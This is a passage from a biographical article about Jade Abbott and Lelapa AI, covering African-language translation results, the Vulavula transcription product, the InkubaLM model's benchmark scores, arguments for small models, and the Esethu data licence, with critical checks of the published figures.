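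The fine-tuned NLLB model again came close to the commercial models, averaging 67.3 on COMET across both translation directions for all six languages, against 68.3 for GPT-5.4 and 68.0 for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. The two commercial models had a clearer lead on whole documents, scoring 48.3 each against 44.0 for the best open model.

The paper concluded that having data from the right field was "decisive", but its results are more mixed. NLLB already averaged 65.9 before any fine-tuning. The new data raised its English-to-Yoruba score from 61.9 to 67.3, but made no difference for translation into isiZulu or Northern Sotho. The evidence that data from the wrong field does harm is stronger. For translation into Hausa, NLLB scored 61.9 without fine-tuning, 62.8 after training on the scientific text and only 55.7 after training on news.

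Unlike the 2020 paper, this one has no systematic human evaluation of the models' output. Its authors relied on automatic scores and on other AI models as judges, and left evaluation by bilingual experts for later. They also accepted part of the earlier criticism about who makes the decisions. Translators had led the creation of new scientific terms, but the authors acknowledged that these choices might not suit every community. They therefore offered the glossaries for discussion instead of as official standards.

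## Co-founding Lelapa AI and the work as chief technology officer

Lelapa AI began in 2022 as an attempt to fund African language technology by selling it. Abbott had found raising grants for Masakhane slow and painful, and in her 2025 talk she argued that grants were also unreliable. The United States had just cut its foreign aid, and by her figure 90 percent of African NGOs relied on international funding. She wanted recipients to treat such money as an investment in something that could later support itself.

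Mzekandaba (2026), in *Lelapa AI eyes faster, ambitious growth*, lists six founders: Abbott, chief executive Pelonomi Moiloa, Vukosi Marivate, Pravesh Ranchod, Benjamin Rosman and George Konidaris. Many accounts name only Abbott and Moiloa. According to Lelapa AI's *Meet The Team Behind Resource-Efficient AI*, Moiloa had studied biomedical and electrical engineering and led data science teams in finance. The other four were academics. Ranchod and Rosman helped run a robotics and AI laboratory at the University of the Witwatersrand in Johannesburg, and Konidaris directed a robotics laboratory at Brown University in the United States.

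The group had so many roboticists that it could easily have chosen another field. Abbott argued for language, which she described to TechCabal as "the enabler," because she thought solving it would open the way to every other use of AI in Africa.

Abbott is Lelapa AI's chief technology officer, according to the company, TechCabal and her conference biographies. Innovators Under 35 listed her as chief operating officer in 2024, probably by mistake. She oversees the engineers and researchers and works closely on finding and curating data. She told TechCabal that the hardest part had been "letting go of code", because she finds it easier to build something than to explain what is in her head.

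The company raised its first investment in February 2023. Briter's *Mozilla Corporation* gives the amount as $2.5 million, while the company's recruitment profile on OfferZen, *About Lelapa AI*, gives $2.7 million. The investors included Mozilla Ventures, Atlantica Ventures and Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist. Lelapa AI would now depend on investors, rather than donors, until its sales covered its costs.

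### Vulavula and the path of a call

The company's main product is Vulavula, whose name means "to talk" in Xitsonga. NGO Pulse's *AI-driven Vulavula to champion African languages* (2023) reported that in March 2023 Moiloa expected it to reach the market within two months. The beta version transcribed speech in English, Afrikaans, isiZulu and Sesotho. By the time of the Innovators Under 35 profile, the company had also released an interface that let other firms' software use the service, and it had 100 users.

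Spotlight in Africa's *Powering Africa's AI Inclusion* mentions early projects such as a search for African artefacts held overseas and live translation between mothers and healthcare workers. By September 2026 the company was selling Vulavula mainly to call centres in telecoms and financial services. Abbott had described call-centre transcription as a "boring use case" in her InfoQ interview, and agreed with the host that the money was in boring work.

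Suppose a customer phones her bank and talks with an agent in isiZulu. The bank's systems work in English, so they can't search the recording afterwards. Vulavula transcribes the call into isiZulu text, then translates the text into English. The bank's software can then search the translation for complaints, check whether the agent followed the rules, or count how often customers raise the same problem.

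Each step depends on the one before, so the quality of the speech recognition limits the quality of everything that follows. For example, isiZulu builds "not" into the verb, so *ngiyafuna* means "I want" and *angifuni* means "I don't want". If *angifuni* is transcribed as *ngiyafuna*, even a perfect translation will record a refusal as a request.

Speech matters more to the company than one might guess from its published language model. Abbott told her 2025 audience that its main technologies were transcription and translation, and she called text "a lossy compression" of speech. Moiloa told Mzekandaba that the company had built speech generation for three languages and wanted to extend it to all the languages it offers, which would let devices answer people aloud.

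### Acting out the training data

Call centres already have thousands of recordings, but privacy rules prevent Lelapa AI from training on them, so the company makes its own. It sets up a system that imitates a call centre, hires people who have worked as agents, and pays others to phone in, following guidelines on what to discuss.

This lets the team decide in advance who should be in the data. If the software has to work equally well for male and female callers of certain ages in Johannesburg, the team can recruit speakers to match. When the model fails on a client's calls, staff examine a small sample of them for common features. They then record new calls with those features, or add realistic noise to the old ones. The process extends the bug method Abbott developed at Retro Rabbit.

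In an acted call, a person paid to complain about a missing payment may not speak like someone who has actually lost one, and the team can't script problems it hasn't thought of. The samples of client calls help correct this, but Abbott gave no figures comparing how models perform on acted and real calls.

### InkubaLM

In 2024 the company released InkubaLM, a small language model for isiZulu, isiXhosa, Swahili, Hausa and Yoruba. *Inkuba* is isiZulu for dung beetle, an insect that can move many times its own weight. Abbott and ten co-authors described the model in *InkubaLM* (Tonja, Dossou and colleagues, 2024). The model has 422 million parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, while the models they tested it against had between one and eight billion.

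The team trained InkubaLM from scratch on 2.4 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). About 1.9 billion came from the five African languages and the rest from English and French, which many Africans mix with their own languages. But the figures for the individual African languages add up to 2.5 billion. The Yoruba count is probably wrong, because it implies 345 tokens per sentence, compared with 19 to 33 for the others.

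Training took 16 days on eight Nvidia A100 processors in a Google data centre region in South-East Asia, with computing credits from Microsoft. The paper estimates emissions of 53.76 kg of carbon dioxide. One 400-watt processor would cause that amount in 16 days at 0.35 kg per kilowatt-hour, so the estimate seems to cover one processor instead of eight. The corrected figure would be about 430 kg. Abbott has urged developers to publish such estimates with their models.

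Tonja and colleagues tested InkubaLM against six other models without fine-tuning any of them or giving them worked examples. AfriMMLU contains multiple-choice knowledge questions. AfriXNLI tests whether a model can tell if one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither.

| Test (average score) | InkubaLM, 0.4 billion | LLaMa 3, 8 billion | Best of the seven |
|---|---|---|---|
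| Sentiment, three languages | 30.9 | 27.2 | MobiLlama, 34.9 |
| English into African languages (BLEU) | 8.2 | 3.8 | lola_v1, 9.8 |
| African languages into English (BLEU) | 6.8 | 17.1 | LLaMa 3, 17.1 |
| AfriMMLU | 26.2 | 28.1 | Gemma, 30.3 |
| AfriXNLI | 33.5 | 37.7 | BLOOMZ, 41.5 |

The paper's claim that InkubaLM beats many larger models at sentiment analysis (judging whether a text is positive, negative or neutral) depends on its Swahili result. InkubaLM scored 42.5 in Swahili, the best of any model tested, but came last in Hausa and second to last in Yoruba.

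The scores for translation out of English are less reliable. Two of the rivals, SmolLM and MobiLlama, have identical scores in four of the five languages, probably because someone copied a row. InkubaLM's five scores average 7.9, slightly below the published figure. Its isiZulu score is a surprising 21, while the other four average 4.7.

On the two remaining tests, InkubaLM did about as well as guessing, which would score roughly 25 percent on AfriMMLU's four options and 33 percent on AfriXNLI's three. *Lugha-Llama* (2025) confirms this for AfriXNLI, reporting scores between 33.2 and 34.0 in the five languages InkubaLM was trained on. In *AfriHate* (2025), a test of detecting hateful and abusive language, InkubaLM averaged 25.4 with 20 examples to learn from. SetFit, a method for training small classifiers, averaged 53.0.

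The company's publicity overstated InkubaLM's results. Shikwambane (2024), in *InkubaLM* on the company's blog, wrote that the model had beaten LLaMa 3 on AfriXNLI, although the table in the model's paper shows it losing by four points. *MzansiText and MzansiLM* (Lombard, Mawere and colleagues, 2026) repeats a version of the mistake, describing InkubaLM as matching or exceeding LLaMa 3 on both AfriXNLI and AfriMMLU. Abbott was more careful in her talk, saying only that the model performed comparably on some tasks.

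Tonja and colleagues intended InkubaLM as a base for others to fine-tune, so tests without fine-tuning may understate its value. Abbott told InfoQ that when her team fine-tuned a small model trained mainly on Swahili and a much larger English one for the same tasks, the Swahili model did far better, but she gave no scores. The small model was probably InkubaLM, whose training text was half Swahili.

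Lombard and colleagues at the University of Cape Town included the isiZulu and isiXhosa portions of InkubaLM's training text in their own collection. Only 27 percent of the words remained after they filtered out duplicates and low-quality text. Some of the discarded text merely repeated what they had from other sources, but InkubaLM still seems to have been trained on a good deal of poor material.

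### "General for whom?"

When Abbott argues publicly for small models, she starts from the problem to be solved. In her view, a team that knows its users, their language and their hardware can work out how much data it needs and how large a model it can run. She says Lelapa AI keeps about ten models and switches between them. When people talk about artificial general intelligence, she asks, "General for whom?" Her point is that a system can seem general to English speakers while failing most of the world.

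She recommends several ways to make a model smaller or less expensive to train. In distillation, a small model learns to imitate a large one. Quantization stores each parameter less precisely, for instance in 8 bits instead of 32. That change would cut the storage for InkubaLM's parameters from about 1.7 gigabytes to 0.4, and for an eight-billion-parameter model from 32 gigabytes to 8.

A third technique, LoRA, reduces the computing resources needed for fine-tuning. It trains two thin matrices and adds their product to a large original matrix, instead of adjusting every number in the original. A matrix of 2,048 by 2,048 has about 4.2 million numbers. Two matrices of 2,048 by 16 have 65,536 between them, or 1.6 percent as many.

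Lombard and colleagues provide a good independent test of her argument. They trained MzansiLM, a model with 125 million parameters, on South Africa's 11 official written languages. When they fine-tuned it only to turn structured facts into isiXhosa sentences, it achieved a BLEU score of 20.65 on that task, compared with 8.9 for Aya, a multilingual model with 13 billion parameters. When they fine-tuned it on all their tasks together, it scored zero on the same task.

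This strongly supports building a model for one purpose, but only for some purposes. MzansiLM was much worse than Aya at writing isiXhosa news headlines, scoring 5.67 to Aya's 15.2 on chrF, a letter-based measure. Both MzansiLM and much larger models of the same type did little better than chance on reasoning questions with a few worked examples. The larger models' results support Abbott's complaint about the word "general", but they don't show that a small model can do better.

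Translation results are similar. In AfriScience-MT, the small models did about as well as the commercial ones on sentences but not on whole documents. The large models are also improving. Abbott's talk included an old ChatGPT answer that counted in isiZulu as "Ku-one, Ku-two, Ku-three", which she acknowledged OpenAI had since fixed. Moiloa also told Mzekandaba that models had got better at some local languages. Cost, privacy and the ability to run on modest hardware may therefore be more lasting reasons than accuracy to choose a small model.

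Lelapa AI claims that its translation models need 60 percent less computing and 60 percent less data than developers normally use to adapt a model to a new language. Mzekandaba's article gives no baseline or translation scores to support the claim.

Abbott's figure for the share of the internet that is in English is doubtful. She said 89 percent in the talk and told InfoQ it was "98 or some other large percentage", but her 2018 paper with Martinus put it at 53.5 percent. The web can't have changed that much in seven years, and the higher figures may come from the training text of a particular language model. The paper's figure is the safest of the three, and it still supports her argument because the share for South Africa's other official languages is tiny.

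### The Esethu licence and who benefits from shared data

Smaller models still need data, and communities that create it may gain little by giving it away. In *Power to the People?*, Birhane, Isaac and colleagues (2022) used Masakhane's translation project as a case study of this risk. They praised the control it gave participants, but warned that companies could use the open datasets to improve their own products without helping speakers of the languages. Those who already had the most data and computing power might then benefit most. Six of the seven authors worked at Google or its AI laboratory, DeepMind.

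Masakhane has been contrasted with a Māori project in New Zealand whose participants recorded and labelled 300 hours of speech in ten days, then refused to share it with outside companies. Such a refusal protects a community's control over its data, but it can also keep the data from researchers and small local firms.

Abbott and Wilhelmina Nekoto, the Namibian researcher from Masakhane, had worked with others on a collection of more than 5,000 sentences in Oshindonga, a dialect of Oshiwambo, with English translations. They didn't release it because no existing licence would have ensured that its creators benefited. Rajab, Aremu, Abbott, Moiloa, Nekoto and colleagues proposed a solution in *The Esethu Framework* (2025).

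The Esethu licence lets anyone use a dataset for research and other non-commercial purposes under a standard Creative Commons licence. Companies need a separate commercial licence, which is free for African companies and carries a fee for others. A company counts as African if it is registered and headquartered in an African country, or if its largest shareholding is African. The agreement requires all income to go towards new datasets in isiXhosa or other African languages.

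The first dataset under the licence contains ten hours of isiXhosa speech. Four men and four women read articles from a government magazine aloud on their own phones and computers. Before this, only about 61 hours of isiXhosa speech were publicly available, although the language has about eight million native speakers.

Rajab and colleagues used the recordings to fine-tune MMS, a speech model from Meta that covers more than 1,000 languages. They measured the word error rate:

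word error rate = (wrong words + missing words + extra words) / words in the correct transcript

The error rate fell from 35.6 to 31.0 percent. The training set had under eight hours of speech from four people. The improvement is encouraging for so little data, but the test set had only 40 minutes of speech, roughly 2,600 words, from two people. The drop amounts to about 120 fewer errors, and the result might have been different with two other speakers.

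The word error rate was 31 percent, but only 5.2 percent of characters were wrong, so a typical faulty word probably had one or two bad letters. A reader could often guess the right word, although a translation system might not recover it.

The plan for growth is much less certain than the speech result. Rajab and colleagues projected that licence fees could pay for expanding the collection from 10 hours to 893 in a year, with 700 speakers and four full-time transcribers, but they reported no licence income. In her talk, Abbott described the hiring as though it had happened.

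The projection also doesn't follow from its stated assumptions. Monthly income starts at 1 percent of the cost of the original dataset and grows by 20 percent each quarter. Over a year this adds up to about 16 percent of that cost, enough to pay for fewer than two more hours at the original cost per hour. To reach 893 hours, the cost per hour would have to fall more than 500-fold, or the dataset would need far more buyers than the paper mentions.

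The licence addresses part of the criticism by Birhane and colleagues, because a large foreign company can no longer legally build a product from the data without paying. Enforcement could be difficult, though, since outsiders can rarely tell what a company used to train its models. The licence also favours African companies, including Lelapa AI, which does not necessarily benefit speakers. The eight readers were paid for their recordings, and future speakers would be paid from the fees. But under the published extracts from the commercial agreement, its two parties choose the new datasets, and the isiXhosa community has no vote.

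### Recognition and the position in late 2026

Abbott has received honours for her work in industry, at Masakhane and at Lelapa AI. South Africa's Inspiring Fifty list included her in 2020, and the Mail & Guardian newspaper named her one of its 200 Young South Africans in 2021. MIT Technology Review chose her for Innovators Under 35 in 2024. Moiloa appeared on *Time* magazine's 2023 list of the 100 most influential people in AI.

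In late November 2026, Lelapa AI's *The Team Building the Future of Resource-Efficient AI* still listed Abbott as chief technology officer and Moiloa as chief executive. It also listed Rosman as chief scientist, Marivate as CIO and Konidaris as an adviser, but no longer included Ranchod. Moiloa had told Mzekandaba in September that the company wanted to increase its revenue and expand to languages outside Africa.

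It is unclear how Lelapa AI will pay for this. Abbott said in April 2025 that the seed money was running low and that the company was raising a Series A, usually a startup's first large investment round. In May 2026 the startup tracker Liners still listed only the 2023 seed round, and Mzekandaba's September article mentions no new investment. The Series A had probably not closed by May, unless the company had kept it private.
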